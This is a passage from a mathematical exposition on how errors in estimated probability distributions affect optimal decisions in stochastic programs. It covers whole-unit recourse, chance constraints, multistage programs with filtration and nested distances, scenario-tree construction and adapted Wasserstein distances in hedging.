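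Two common features of planning problems make the loss jump. Some corrections come only in whole units, such as trucks, which cost the same full or nearly empty. Some plans must meet a requirement with a set probability, such as covering demand on 95% of days. That probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when the plan covers demand and 0 when it doesn't.

### A carrier that charges by the truck

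A firm must sign with one of two carriers before it knows the weight of its next shipment. Carrier A charges 100 per truck, and a truck holds 20 tonnes. Carrier B charges 7 per tonne. The forecast is exactly 20 tonnes, so the firm signs with A and expects to pay 100. The shipment weighs 20.01 tonnes and needs a second truck.

| | Forecast, 20 tonnes | Truth, 20.01 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier A | 100 | 200 |
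| Carrier B | 140 | 140.07 |

W1 is 0.01, yet the optimal risks differ by 40.07 and the excess risk is 59.93. If the true weight is 20.0001 tonnes, W1 falls to 0.0001 and both errors barely change.

As with the yes-or-no decisions about power plants, the choice between the carriers does not make the loss jump. The loss jumps because the firm must choose a whole number of trucks after it learns ξ.

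### Replacing the jump by a ramp

The example depends on a shipment that weighs exactly one truckload. If the true weight varies smoothly, few shipments lie close to the jump, and a small W1 again limits the error. Let ξ be a single number whose density under P is at most M, and write P(ξ > t) and Q(ξ > t) for the probabilities that ξ exceeds a threshold t. Let g be a ramp that is 0 up to t − w, rises in a straight line to 1 at t, and stays at 1. The ramp is never below the jump, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/w. Therefore

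Q(ξ > t) ≤ E[g] under Q ≤ E[g] under P + W1/w ≤ P(ξ > t) + M·w + W1/w.

The last step holds because g differs from the jump only between t − w and t, where P has a probability of at most M·w. A narrow ramp makes M·w small and W1/w large. The best width is w = √(W1/M), and a ramp that starts at t instead of ending there gives the same limit in the other direction, so

|P(ξ > t) − Q(ξ > t)| ≤ 2√(M·W1).

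For M = 1 and W1 = 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.2.

On the sloping part, g averages only about half the height of the jump, so M·w/2 can replace M·w. This tightens the bound to √(2M·W1), or 0.14 in the example. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011), an introduction to a technique for bounding distances between distributions, gives the bound in this form. The newsvendor's forecast that placed all demands between 75 and 85 at 85 attains it. With M = 0.01 and W1 = 0.5, the bound is 0.1, which equals the difference between the true probability of a demand below 85 (0.85) and the forecast probability (0.75). Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, expected that no exponent better than 1/2 was possible but had no example to confirm it. Shrinking the interval from 75 to 85 towards a point provides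 such an example.

Only one of the two distributions needs a density, so Q may be a list of recorded weights. But for a random sample, the ramp gives a bound much larger than the typical error. With 10,000 records of a weight that is uniform between 0 and 100, W1 averages at most 0.5 and the bound is 0.1, while the recorded share of shipments above a threshold is typically wrong by 0.005 or less. Gaunt and Li point out the same looseness in the central limit theorem. The W1 distance between a standardized sum of n independent terms and the normal distribution shrinks like 1/√n. The ramp then gives a bound on the error in the probabilities that shrinks only like n^(−1/4), although the error itself also shrinks like 1/√n.

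The exponent is smaller if the density is unbounded near the threshold t. If the density grows like |ξ − t|^(−a) there, with a between 0 and 1, the probability within w of t is of order w^(1−a) instead of w. Choosing w to balance this probability against W1/w gives an error of order W1^((1−a)/(2−a)). For example, the exponent is 1/3 when a = 1/2.

For carrier A's bill, the ramp can replace all the jumps at once. Let the weight be uniform between 0 and 100, so that the bill averages 300 and jumps by 100 at each of the weights 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Five ramps of width w have a common Lipschitz constant of 100/w, and the bill's average can be wrong by at most

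100·(5·M·w/2 + W1/w), which for the best w is 100·√(10·M·W1).

Suppose a faulty scale rounds every load that is up to 2 tonnes above a whole number of truckloads down to that number. It misreads a tenth of all loads, by 1 tonne on average, so W1 is 0.1 and the bound is 10. The average bill based on the recorded loads is 290, so the error is 10, equal to the bound. If the firm could pay for fractions of a truck at 5 per tonne, the same scale would cause an error of 0.5.

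*Weak continuity of risk functionals with applications to stochastic programming* (2016) gives a more general result for corrections in whole units. When P has a density, the scenarios at which the loss of a given decision jumps have probability zero. From this and a condition on the tails, the paper derives stability under weak convergence, but without a rate.

### Differences in probability over polyhedra

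When P has no density, a useful distance must be sensitive to a load crossing a threshold, however small the change. The Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference between P(ξ ≤ t) and Q(ξ ≤ t) over all t, has this property when ξ is a single number. Houda considers it a defect that this distance equals 1, its maximum, for two certain outcomes as close as 20 and 20.01. It is a defect for a newsvendor, but it is appropriate for carrier A, whose bill doubles between those two loads.

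If ξ is a list of numbers, the loss of a whole-unit program jumps along flat boundaries. Suppose a firm serves two towns with separate trucks. The pairs of demands that need two trucks for the first town and three for the second form a rectangle. If one truck can serve both towns, the number of trucks depends on total demand, so the boundaries are slanted lines. These flat-sided regions are polyhedra. The polyhedral discrepancy is the largest difference |P(B) − Q(B)| over all polyhedra B with at most k faces, where k depends on the program.

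The ramp also limits this discrepancy if P puts little probability into thin strips. If any strip of width w between two parallel planes has probability at most K·w, ramps at all the faces show that the discrepancy is at most 2√(kK·W1). A limit on the joint density of the list is not enough, because a strip is infinitely long and can contain a lot of probability even at low density. Gaunt and Li overlook this in their general theorem for several dimensions, but their result for normal distributions is correct. If each of m components has variance 1, the probability that all of them stay below given limits changes by at most 2√(A·W1), with A = √(2·ln m) + 2. A is 4.1 for ten components and only 5.7 for a thousand.

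Within each region the loss may still vary, for instance because of fuel costs, so Rachev and Römisch combine polyhedra with Lipschitz functions. Their distance ζ is the largest difference between P and Q in the expected value of a function that equals f(ξ) inside a polyhedron B and 0 outside, where f has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and B has at most k faces. As they define it, the distance is infinite whenever some such polyhedron has different probabilities under P and Q, because one can add any constant to f. Römisch and Vigerske note in *Quantitative stability of fully random mixed-integer two-stage stochastic programs* that the definition lacks a growth condition. With the condition |f(ξ)| ≤ max{1, ‖ξ‖}, the distance is finite and the proof works.

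### The fractional exponent

Theorem 3.6 of Rachev and Römisch bounds the optimal risk of two-stage programs whose corrections are partly in whole units. The prices of the corrections are fixed, and the requirements may be random. The theorem assumes relatively complete recourse, a correction cost that cannot fall without limit, rational coefficients, and a finite average of ‖ξ‖ᵖ under P for some p above 1. If r is the number of requirements that the corrections must meet, and Q is close enough to P, then

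|v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ L·ζ(P,Q)^((p−1)/(p−1+r)),

where both optimal risks cover decisions in a bounded neighbourhood of the truly best ones.

The exponent is below 1 because the number of regions is unlimited. Carrier A's bill has a jump every 20 tonnes, however heavy the shipment. The proof cuts the scenarios off at a distance R from the origin. Inside the cutoff there are at most about Rʳ regions, because r requirements span an r-dimensional space, and each region adds an error of order ζ. Beyond the cutoff the loss grows no faster than ‖ξ‖, and the finite average of ‖ξ‖ᵖ limits the contribution of these scenarios to about R^(1−p). The total is of order

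Rʳ·ζ + R^(1−p).

Setting R = ζ^(−1/(p−1+r)) makes the two terms equal and gives the exponent in the theorem. If all scenarios lie in a bounded region, one fixed R covers them, so the second term disappears and the bound is L·ζ.

Römisch and Vigerske extend the theorem to random prices. The loss can then grow like ‖ξ‖², and its slope inside the cutoff can reach R. They allow f to grow accordingly, as in the Fortet–Mourier distance of order 2, and the two terms become R^(r+1)·ζ and R^(2−p). This requires p above 2 and gives the exponent (p − 2)/(p + r − 1). The table shows both exponents and, in brackets, what each makes of a distance of 0.0001 before multiplication by L:

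| Finite average of ‖ξ‖ᵖ up to p | Requirements r | Fixed prices | Random prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 (0.001) | 1/2 (0.01) |
| 4 | 5 | 3/8 (0.03) | 1/4 (0.1) |
| 10 | 5 | 9/14 (0.003) | 4/7 (0.005) |
| 4 | 20 | 3/23 (0.3) | 2/23 (0.45) |

With many requirements and moderately heavy tails, improving the estimate hardly lowers the bound. The bound is an upper limit, and its proof adds up the worst error in every region. Neither paper gives an example in which the error in the optimal risk shrinks this slowly.

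For bounded scenarios, Rachev and Römisch show that the error in the optimal risk from N observations is of order √(ln N/N), even though ζ is at least as large as W1. The dimension m of ξ affects only the constant, whereas W1 has the rate N^(−1/m). This rate is possible because polyhedra with a limited number of faces are a simple enough family that a sample can estimate all their probabilities at once. If all corrections are in whole units and only the requirements are random, Römisch and Vigerske add that the Kolmogorov distance is enough. For a list of numbers, this distance compares the probabilities that every component stays below a limit.

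### A bound with a constant that does not shrink

Peyrouset and Tran propose a bound for whole-unit corrections that keeps W1. They compare the correction problem with its relaxation, which allows fractions of a unit. The relaxed cost is never higher than the true cost, and the integrality gap γ is the most by which it can be lower, over all decisions and scenarios. If only the requirements are random, dual prices give the relaxed cost a Lipschitz constant L. Passing from one scenario to another through the relaxation, the true cost then rises by at most

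L·‖ξ − ξ′‖ + γ,

and their regret-domination theorem yields |v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ L·W1(P,Q) + γ.

For the firm with two carriers, L is 7, the price per tonne of carrier B. The gap γ is 100, because a load just above a full truckload needs a whole extra truck, while the relaxation counts only a small fraction of one. With weights of 20 and 20.01 tonnes, the bound is 100.07 and the actual change is 40.07. With the faulty scale, the bound is 100.7, ten times the actual error. The bound is still 100 when Q equals P, so it cannot be used to prove that better estimates lead to a better forecast of the optimal risk. It is useful when γ is small compared with the total. For example, a firm that fills a thousand trucks a day has the same gap of 100, which is about 0.1% of its bill.

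Charles Blair and Robert Jeroslow proved an inequality of this form in 1977. They showed that the cost of a whole-unit program changes by at most a multiple of the change in its requirements plus a constant. Rachev and Römisch use this result for scenarios beyond their cutoff.

Peyrouset and Tran's theorem can give a tighter bound than the one they derive from it. Their transport cost includes γ even for probability that stays in place, where the loss does not change. The theorem still applies if the transport cost of staying in place is zero, and γ then counts only in proportion to the probability that moves. If a planner deletes scenarios with a total probability of 0.05, the γ term then adds 5 to the bound instead of 100. This does not help when P has a density and Q is a list of scenarios, because all the probability has to move.

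The gap is zero if the relaxation always has an optimal solution in whole units. This happens when a single kind of goods flows through a network whose capacities and demands are whole numbers, because every corner of the set of possible flows then has whole-number coordinates. The risk bound then holds with W1, as it does for continuous corrections. In Peyrouset and Tran's application, several kinds of goods share the network's capacity, so an optimal solution in whole units is generally not guaranteed.

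Whole-number scenarios help even when the gap is not zero. If both distributions allow only whole tonnes, two different loads are at least 1 tonne apart, so a jump of 100 in the loss is a rate of at most 100 per tonne. The risk bound then holds with L = 100. This constant is large, but the error still goes to zero as W1 does.

Peyrouset and Tran also give bounds without γ for two problems, but neither bound holds. The first problem is to fill a knapsack of limited capacity with the most valuable items. In their numerical example, the lightest item weighs 6 and is worth 30. Raising the capacity from 5 to 6 therefore raises the value from 0 to 30, but their formula allows an increase of only 15. The second problem is to assign customers to warehouses. The bound relies on reusing an old assignment after demand changes, but that assignment may no longer fit the warehouses' capacities.

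### Requirements that must hold with a set probability

Suppose a utility buys power in advance at 2 per unit and must cover demand with probability at least 0.95. Demand is 50 with probability 0.95 and 90 otherwise, so the utility buys 50 units and pays 100. If the estimated probabilities are 0.949 and 0.051, it has to buy 90 units and pay 180. The estimated and true distributions differ by only 0.04 in W1 and 0.001 in polyhedral discrepancy, but the utility pays 80 more than it needs to.

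If the error goes the other way, with an estimate of 0.95 and a true value of 0.949, the utility buys 50 units and pays 80 less than it would at the true optimum, but its probability of covering demand is below the limit. The excess risk is negative here, which is impossible when the set of allowed decisions does not depend on the distribution. Judging a plan therefore requires knowing both its cost and how far it breaks the limit.

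Tian and Royset (2025), in *Approximating Rockafellians Mitigate Distributional Perturbations*, give an even simpler example of failure. They minimize x² subject to a certain event having probability at least one half. The event's probability is exactly one half for every x, so every x is allowed and x = 0 is best. If the estimated probability is even slightly lower, no x is allowed.

The theorem of Rachev and Römisch for probability constraints excludes these cases by requiring metric regularity. In plain words, a small change in the required probability must call for only a proportionate change in the decision. Precisely, there is a constant a such that, for any decision x near a best one and any required level near the original, some decision within a distance of

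a × (the amount by which x falls short of that level)

meets it. If demand is uniform between 0 and 100, each extra percentage point of coverage takes one more unit, so a is 100. In the utility's problem, going from 0.95 to 0.951 takes 40 more units, and going to 0.9501 takes 40 as well, so no a is large enough. At a required level of 0.94 the same demand distribution causes no difficulty, because buying 50 units leaves a margin of 0.01.

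Let δ be the polyhedral discrepancy, and let x be the best decision under P for a required level p. By regularity, some decision within a·δ of x meets the level p + δ under P, so it meets p under Q. If the cost changes by at most c per unit of x, then v(Q) is at most v(P) + c·a·δ. Regularity near x also gives the reverse inequality for small δ. For uniform demand and a price of 2, the optimal cost changes by at most 200·δ. If the forecast places all demands between 75 and 85 at 85 and the required level is 0.76, then δ is 0.1 and the bound is 20. The utility should buy 76 units but buys 85, which costs 18 more.

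Henrion and Römisch, in *Metric regularity and quantitative stability in stochastic programs with probabilistic constraints*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for regularity. When the probability of meeting the requirement changes smoothly with x, it is enough for some permitted move away from the best decision to raise that probability at a positive rate. Their later paper, *Hölder and Lipschitz stability of solution sets in programs with probabilistic constraints* (2004), uses the Kolmogorov distance to bound how far the best decisions themselves move, for a class of distributions with a concavity property that includes the normal distributions.

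### Paying for a shortfall instead of forbidding it

Tian and Royset change the problem rather than assume regularity. Instead of forbidding a plan that misses the required probability, they charge for the shortfall. In the simplest version, the decision-maker minimizes

cost + (1/λ)·max{0, p − estimated probability of meeting the requirement}.

They prove that the plug-in decisions of this penalized problem approach the truly best decisions as the estimate improves, provided the decisions stay in a bounded region and λ goes to zero more slowly than D, the largest error in the estimated probability over all allowed decisions. The proof does not assume regularity.

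Suppose the utility with the estimate of 0.949 uses λ = 0.0001. Buying 50 units costs 100 plus a charge of 0.001/0.0001 = 10, and buying 90 costs 180, so the utility correctly buys 50. With λ = 0.00001, the charge rises to 100 and the utility buys 90 again. The penalty must be weak enough to allow for errors in the estimate but strong enough to enforce the limit. If 0.949 is the true probability, the weaker penalty (λ = 0.0001) leads the utility to break the limit by 0.001. The convergence theorem does not determine which λ to use for a single estimate of unknown accuracy.

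To prove a rate of convergence, Tian and Royset need metric subregularity, which is weaker than regularity because it has to hold only at the original required level, not at nearby ones. The utility's problem satisfies it at 0.95, because any purchase just below 50 units has a coverage of zero, far below the required level.

They also consider estimates that converge only weakly, such as a forecast of 20.01 for a demand that is certainly 20. D does not shrink as such a forecast approaches 20, because a purchase of 20 units covers demand with probability 1 under the truth and 0 under the estimate. They therefore build the ramp into the problem by counting a scenario that misses the requirement by less than a width θ as partly covered, in proportion to how nearly it is met. With θ = 0.1, a purchase of 20 units counts as 90% covered when demand is 20.01. θ must shrink as the estimate improves,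 but the error in the distribution, measured by the bounded Lipschitz distance, must shrink faster than θ·λ.

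## Decisions taken in stages as information arrives

In a two-stage program the decision-maker acts once, learns the uncertain quantity and then makes corrections. A multistage program has several such rounds. A hydropower company, for example, sets its water release every week knowing only the rainfall so far, so it chooses a rule that assigns a release to each possible rainfall history. In multistage programs, a small W1 distance between the true and the estimated distribution no longer guarantees a small error in the optimal risk, even if the loss is Lipschitz.

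### A signal that gives away the return

A trader sees a signal ξ₁, picks a position x between −1 and 1, and then loses −x·ξ₂, where the return ξ₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Under P the signal is always 0, so the trader learns nothing from it and every position has a risk of 0. Under Q the signal is ε·ξ₂ for some tiny ε > 0. The trader can then gain 1 every time by choosing x = 1 after a positive signal and x = −1 after a negative one, so v(Q) = −1.

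Let the distance between two scenarios be the gap between their signals plus the gap between their returns. Moving every signal by ε and leaving the returns unchanged turns P into Q, so W1(P,Q) = ε. For each fixed position, the loss has Lipschitz constant 1. The risk bound would therefore limit the difference between the optimal risks to ε, but they differ by 1.

The proof of the risk bound fails here because the decision is now a rule x(ξ₁) instead of a fixed x, and the loss −x(ξ₁)·ξ₂ can change with the signal as fast as the rule does. The best rule under Q goes from −1 to 1 while the signal goes from −ε to ε, a rate of 1/ε. The trader's problem does not limit how fast the rule can change. If it allowed only rules that change the position by at most K per unit of signal, with K ≥ 1, the loss would have Lipschitz constant K and the risk bound would hold with L = K. The bound would be exact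 when Kε is at most 1, because the best such rule would then have a risk of −Kε under Q.

Past data can create the same illusion. Suppose the signal is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the return, and the trader has a record of N pairs of signal and return. No two recorded signals are equal, so in the empirical distribution each signal is paired with a single return and predicts it perfectly. The estimated optimal risk is −1 for every N, but the true one is 0. With 10,000 pairs, W1 averages only about 0.012. If trading also costs 0.1 per unit, the best decision is to stay out, but the trader expects to gain 0.9 each time and loses 0.1 on average.

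In Römisch's 2007 lecture slides the error goes the other way, because the estimate removes information. A buyer needs an amount a by the third period. The price is 3 in the first period, and after that it follows one of two equally likely paths:

| | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 2 + ε | 3 |
| Path 2 | 2 | 1 |

The buyer can tell from the second price which path has occurred. On path 1 the buyer purchases at 2 + ε, and on path 2 the buyer waits a period and purchases at 1, so the optimal risk is (3 + ε)/2 · a. If 2 + ε is rounded down to 2, the buyer can no longer distinguish the paths in the second period. Buying then costs 2 per unit and waiting costs 3 or 1 with equal probability, so the optimal risk is 2a. The rounding changes prices by only ε/2 on average but raises the optimal risk by almost a/2.

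### The multistage claim of 2003

Dupačová and colleagues justified their scenario reduction partly by remarking that linear multistage programs with fixed recourse are stable in the Fortet–Mourier distance whose order is the number of stages, and in W1 if only the requirements are random. They noted that this result needs additional assumptions on the process over time, but did not list them.

Without such assumptions both parts are false. In the trader's example all values stay within 1 + ε of the origin, so a Fortet–Mourier distance of any order goes to zero with ε, just as W1 does. For the part about random requirements, suppose the van from the first section parks at a spot x between −1 and 1 after its driver has seen the signal, and the call comes from ξ₂. The loss is |x − ξ₂|, and only the place of the call is random. Every spot has a risk of 1 under P, but under Q the driver can always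 park in the right place, which brings the risk to 0. The additional assumptions must therefore exclude processes in which a small change in an early value goes with a large change in what follows.

Independence between the stages under both P and Q is sufficient. The past then contains no information about the future, and W1 with the summed distance is the sum of the stages' W1 distances.

The problem affects the power-load experiment if the weekly plan is a multistage program. The 729 load scenarios branch three ways on each of six days, which gives 364 points where a planner does not know what comes next. Ten scenarios can branch at no more than nine points, so a planner who uses them knows the load of the later days too early. The W1 distances in the experiment don't measure this.

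### The filtration distance

Heitsch, Römisch and Strugarek published a remedy in 2006. They kept the distance between the values of the two processes and added a term for the difference in information. This term is named after the filtration, which is the growing record of what is known at each stage.

Heitsch and Römisch, in *Stability and scenario trees for multistage stochastic programs*, restate the result and extend it. Let ξ and ξ̃ be the true and the estimated process, defined side by side on one probability space. Take a best rule for ξ̃, and at each stage replace the decision by its average given only what ξ has revealed so far. If ξ reveals less than ξ̃, this changes the decision. The filtration distance D_f adds up the sizes of these changes over all stages except the first and the last, and at each stage it uses the larger of this change and the one with ξ and ξ̃ exchanged. If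 there are several best rules, the pair with the smallest total counts. The theorem then states that

|v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ L·(‖ξ − ξ̃‖ + D_f(ξ,ξ̃))

for all estimates close enough to the truth. The norm is the r-th root of the average r-th power of the gap. If only costs or only requirements are random, r = 1 is enough. If both are random, r is 2, and if the coefficients that link one stage to the next are random too, r is the number of stages. The theorem also assumes relatively complete recourse for all processes near ξ, and near-optimal decisions that stay in a bounded set.

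In the trader's example, the best position under Q is 1 or −1. Someone who sees only P's constant signal can only average the two, which gives 0, so the position changes by 1 and D_f = 1. The bracket equals 1 + ε, and the actual error is 1. In Römisch's example, the best purchase in the second period is a on one path and 0 on the other. The average is a/2, so the purchase changes by a/2, while the true change in the optimal risk is (1 − ε)·a/2. With only two stages, there is no intermediate stage, so D_f is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier kind.

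Computing D_f requires the best rules of both programs, and D_f violates the triangle inequality. Heitsch and Römisch therefore also use a stronger version, which takes the largest change over all decisions of size at most 1. With it they prove that the set of near-optimal rules moves at most in proportion to the total distance divided by the tolerance, as in the theorem of Römisch and Wets for a single decision. For exactly optimal rules, they prove only that some subsequence of the plug-in rules converges weakly to a best rule as the estimates improve. This means that its averages converge, though the decisions themselves may keep fluctuating.

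### The nested distance

In 2009 Georg Pflug instead built the information into the transport plan. His nested distance is the smallest average gap over couplings that meet an extra condition. Given the histories of both processes up to some stage, the next value of ξ must have the distribution that its own history implies under P, and the next value of ξ̃ must have the distribution that its own history implies under Q. Future values of one process therefore cannot be used to choose the present value of the other.

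The optimal ordinary coupling in the trader's example breaks this condition. It pairs each return under P with the equal return under Q, so P's return depends on Q's earlier signal. Under the condition, P's return must still be 1 or −1 with equal chance once Q's signal is known, but that signal already determines Q's return. The two returns then differ by 2 half the time, which adds 1 on average to the gap of ε between the signals. The condition allows no other coupling, so the nested distance is 1 + ε. For Römisch's two price processes it is 1 + ε/2.

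*New Algorithms And Fast Implementations To Approximate Stochastic Processes* (2020) describes how to compute the nested distance between two finite scenario trees by working backwards. The method first finds the distance between every pair of nodes at the last stage. One stage earlier, the distance between two nodes is the gap between their own values plus the optimal transport distance between their successors, based on the distances just computed. The distance between the roots is the nested distance. With a single stage, it equals W1.

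Pflug and Pichler proved the matching risk bound in 2012. *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* restates it with its conditions. The set of allowed decisions must be convex and the same in every scenario, the loss must be convex in the decision, and it must have one Lipschitz constant L in the scenario for all decisions. Then

|v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ L·(nested distance of P and Q).

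Convexity allows a simple proof, which starts from the best rule for Q and an optimal coupling of the allowed kind. The new decision for each history under P is the average of the decisions that the rule gives for the Q histories coupled with it. This average uses no future information because of the condition on the coupling, and it is an allowed decision because the set of allowed decisions is convex. Because the loss is convex, the loss of the averaged decision is at most the average of the individual losses. Replacing Q's scenarios with P's then raises the expected loss by at most L times the average distance between coupled scenarios.

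For expected losses, the bound also holds without convexity. Instead of averaging, the decision-maker can draw a history of Q at random, stage by stage, according to the coupling, and do what the rule prescribes for that history. The risk of this mixture of rules is the average of their individual risks, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than the mixture's. The paper that restates the 2012 bound uses a similar argument for its own model. *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) extends the convex version to decision-makers who give extra weight to bad outcomes.

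Unlike the filtration distance, the nested distance depends only on the two distributions, so an analyst can compute it before solving the decision problem. However, it can be much larger than a particular problem requires. If the trader must choose a position before seeing the signal, the optimal risk is 0 under both distributions and W1 is a valid bound again, but the nested distance is still 1 + ε.

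### Building a scenario tree

To solve a multistage program numerically, analysts replace the process with a scenario tree. Each node represents a history up to some stage, its branches are the values that may come next, and each path from the root to the final stage is a scenario.

Heitsch and Römisch build a tree from a list of separate scenarios. At each stage they group scenarios that have stayed together so far and have similar current values, then give each group a single value. Each group becomes a node, which branches if a later stage splits the group. The average distance between the original list and the tree is at most the sum of the errors at each stage, so the analyst can divide a total tolerance among the stages in advance.

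This controls the values but not the information. Heitsch and Römisch prove that the error in the optimal risk becomes small as the tolerances go to zero, provided that the original list is close to the true process in the filtration distance. The trader's record of 10,000 pairs does not meet this condition, because each signal in it determines the return. They mention one case that does, a large enough sample from a process with finitely many possible paths. Many recorded histories then coincide, so the record shows how often each continuation follows.

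The paper tests the method on the electricity demand, heat demand and power prices of a German municipal utility. It uses 100 simulated scenarios for every hour of a year, which gives 875,901 nodes, and allows branching only at the end of each month. With a tolerance of 40% of the largest sensible error, the tree had 645,672 nodes and 98 scenarios. With 60%, it had 337,728 nodes and 87 scenarios. Each tree took about 25 seconds to build. If the branches are evenly spread, a tree with 98 scenarios and ten stages has fewer than two branches per node, so it can represent very little uncertainty about the next month. The paper reports no costs or plans computed from these trees.

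### How errors add up over the stages

Pflug and Pichler (the November 2026 paper) bound the nested distance between a process and its tree by the errors at the separate stages. Let e_t be the largest W1 distance at stage t between the true distribution of the next value and the tree's, given the same history. Let κ_t be the expansion factor, which limits how much the total gap between two histories can grow when stage t is added, apart from e_t. If g_t is the average total gap after t stages, then

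g_t ≤ e_t + κ_t·g_{t−1}.

Applying this repeatedly from g₀ = 0 shows that the nested distance is at most the sum of the e_t, each multiplied by the expansion factors of all later stages.

With five stages, errors of 0.1 and a factor of 1, the bound is 0.5. With a factor of 1.5 it is

0.1·(1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + 5.0625) ≈ 1.32,

and the first stage alone contributes more than 0.5. An analyst should therefore approximate the early stages most carefully.

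When the distance adds up the gaps of all stages, the factor is at least 1, because the total still includes the gap in the history. It equals 1 only if the next value does not depend on the past. The table below compares the bound with the exact nested distance when the tree's forecast of the next value is 0.1 too high at each of five stages.

| How the next value depends on the last one | Factor | Bound | Nested distance |
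|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half of any deviation carries over | 1.5 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| All of it carries over (a random walk) | 2 | 3.10 | 1.50 |

The bound is loose in the last two rows because the factor applies to the whole accumulated gap, while the next value depends only on the latest value.

Pflug and Pichler also give a condition for calculating the factors from the true process, but as written it omits the distance between histories. Taken literally, it gives a factor of 1 for the random walk and a bound of 0.5, which is a third of the actual distance. The correct factor is 1 plus the rate at which the distribution of the next value changes with the history.

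This rate also explains the trader's example. Let Q be the true process and P its tree. The tree moves the signal by ε, so e₁ = ε. Signals that differ by ε have return distributions a distance of 1 apart, so the factor is 1 + 1/ε. The bound is therefore ε·(1 + 1/ε) = 1 + ε, which equals the nested distance.

### Quantized and sampled trees

At every node, a quantized tree replaces the distribution of the next value with its best n_t-point approximation, the optimal quantization used for scenario reduction. Pflug and Pichler ask which branching numbers n_t reach a total error of δ with the fewest scenarios. In the solution, each stage is allowed a share of δ proportional to the number of components observed at that stage. A stage needs more branches when the expansion factors after it are large.

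Suppose one number arrives at each of five stages and is uniform over an interval of length 100, so that approximating it with n points leaves an error of 25/n. With factors of 1 and δ = 25, each node needs 5 branches, and the tree has 5⁵ = 3,125 scenarios. With factors of 1.5, the branching numbers are 26, 17, 12, 8 and 5, and the tree has 212,160 scenarios. Halving δ multiplies the number of scenarios by about 2 to the power of the total number of components over all stages, which is 2⁵ = 32 in this example.

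In a sampled tree, the n_t successors of each node are drawn at random. This fixes the problem with the trader's record, which has only one return per signal. With several returns drawn after each signal, the trader can see that the signal predicts nothing.

Pflug and Pichler count about 1/e² draws per node for an error of e, whatever the dimension, and conclude that sampled trees need fewer scenarios than quantized trees when more than two components arrive per stage. This cannot be right, because with a single stage the nested distance is W1, and a quantized distribution has, by definition, the smallest W1 that n points can achieve. Their count omits a condition in their theorem on sampled trees, which also requires the number of draws to be at least of order 1/e^(m+2), where m is the number of components. For small e, this is far more than 1/e².

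With one number per stage, the count agrees with the usual 1/√n rate of a random sample, and the sampled tree needs roughly the square of the number of scenarios in the quantized tree. However, the sampled tree requires only a simulator, while finding the best points for the quantized tree is NP-hard in general.

Confidence is cheaper than accuracy in a sampled tree. By their formula for three stages, halving the error takes 64 times as many scenarios. Lowering the probability of missing the target from 5% to one in ten billion takes at most about 450 times as many. (The paper puts this at 37, but its calculation mixes natural and base-ten logarithms.)

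### Systems whose state depends on earlier decisions

In the programs so far, decisions did not affect the uncertain process. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of controlled systems, the next state depends on the current state, the decision and a random shock. *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* combines both kinds of uncertainty in one program. For example, a warehouse faces market prices that depend on past prices, and transport losses that affect its stock and are independent from one delivery to the next.

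For the independent shocks, the paper proves that the optimal risk changes by at most a weighted sum of the ordinary W1 distances between the true and estimated shock distributions at each stage. The weights come from the Lipschitz constants of the costs, the constraints and the state transitions. They are larger for early stages if a change in the state persists. For example, a unit lost in the first delivery is missing from the stock at every later stage.

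For the history-dependent process, the bound is the smallest average weighted gap between the two processes, taken over couplings that respect what each process has revealed so far. The weight allows for losses that grow steeper far from the origin. If all the Lipschitz constants grow in proportion to ‖ξ‖, the proof requires the average of ‖ξ‖^(3T+1) to be finite, where T is the number of stages. For five stages this is the 16th power, which excludes many heavy-tailed price models. The theorem does not assume a convex loss, but it does assume that decisions are bounded and that at every stage some decision satisfies all constraints with a fixed margin.

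The paper presents its results as avoiding the nested distance and the unweighted version of its distance as equal to W1. Both claims are mistaken, because its distance uses the same couplings as the nested distance. In the trader's example, the unweighted version is about 1, while W1 is ε. The paper also gives stage-by-stage bounds that do avoid the nested distance. These assume that the distribution of the next value changes at a limited rate with the history, and the informative signal violates this assumption because its rate is 1/ε.

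### Hedging in financial markets

In mathematical finance, the nested distance is called the adapted Wasserstein distance. A bank that sells an option hedges by trading the underlying share until the option expires, and every trade depends on the prices so far. Two price models that are close in W1 can therefore lead to very different hedging costs.

*Adapted Wasserstein Distance for Credit Risk* (2026) summarizes the main stability results, which are due to Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl, Beiglböck and Eder. They proved that the error of a superhedge, a trading strategy meant to cover the claim in every scenario, changes at most in proportion to the adapted distance. This holds if the bank adjusts its strategy to the new model, or if it keeps its old strategy and that strategy is Lipschitz. They obtained similar bounds for the average of the worst losses, the best attainable expected utility and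 the prices at which an investor is indifferent to a trade. For call options in models driven by Brownian motion, the bounds cannot be improved.

They split each price process into a drift and a purely random part, and their distance compares how these parts move. It does not compare the price levels themselves, because a sum of gaps between them would grow without limit as trading approaches continuous time. Two price paths that stay 0.1 apart have a total gap of 1 over ten trading dates and 100 over a thousand.

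*Model Risk Static-Hedging a Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization approach* (2026) uses the adapted distance for an investor who holds options on two dates and trades in between. It allows only models in which today's price equals the expected future price. Its stated reason for using the adapted distance is that the problem is difficult under the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

In the adapted distance, the trader's process Q does not converge to any ordinary distribution as ε goes to zero. Two versions of Q with signals of size ε and ε′ are only |ε − ε′| apart, so they get ever closer to one another, but all of them stay at least 1 away from P. Bartl, Beiglböck and Pammer showed that the missing limits are processes that include a specification of what is known at each stage. In the limit of Q, the signal is always 0, but the trader still knows the return.

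## Guarding against the error: robust orders and robust prediction

A decision-maker who knows roughly how wrong the estimate may be can use that knowledge when choosing, instead of only computing the possible damage afterwards. In Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, the decision-maker fixes a radius ε and computes the worst-case risk of each decision, which is its highest risk under any distribution within distance ε of the estimate:

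R_ε(Q,x) = sup R(P′,x) over all P′ with W1(P′,Q) ≤ ε.

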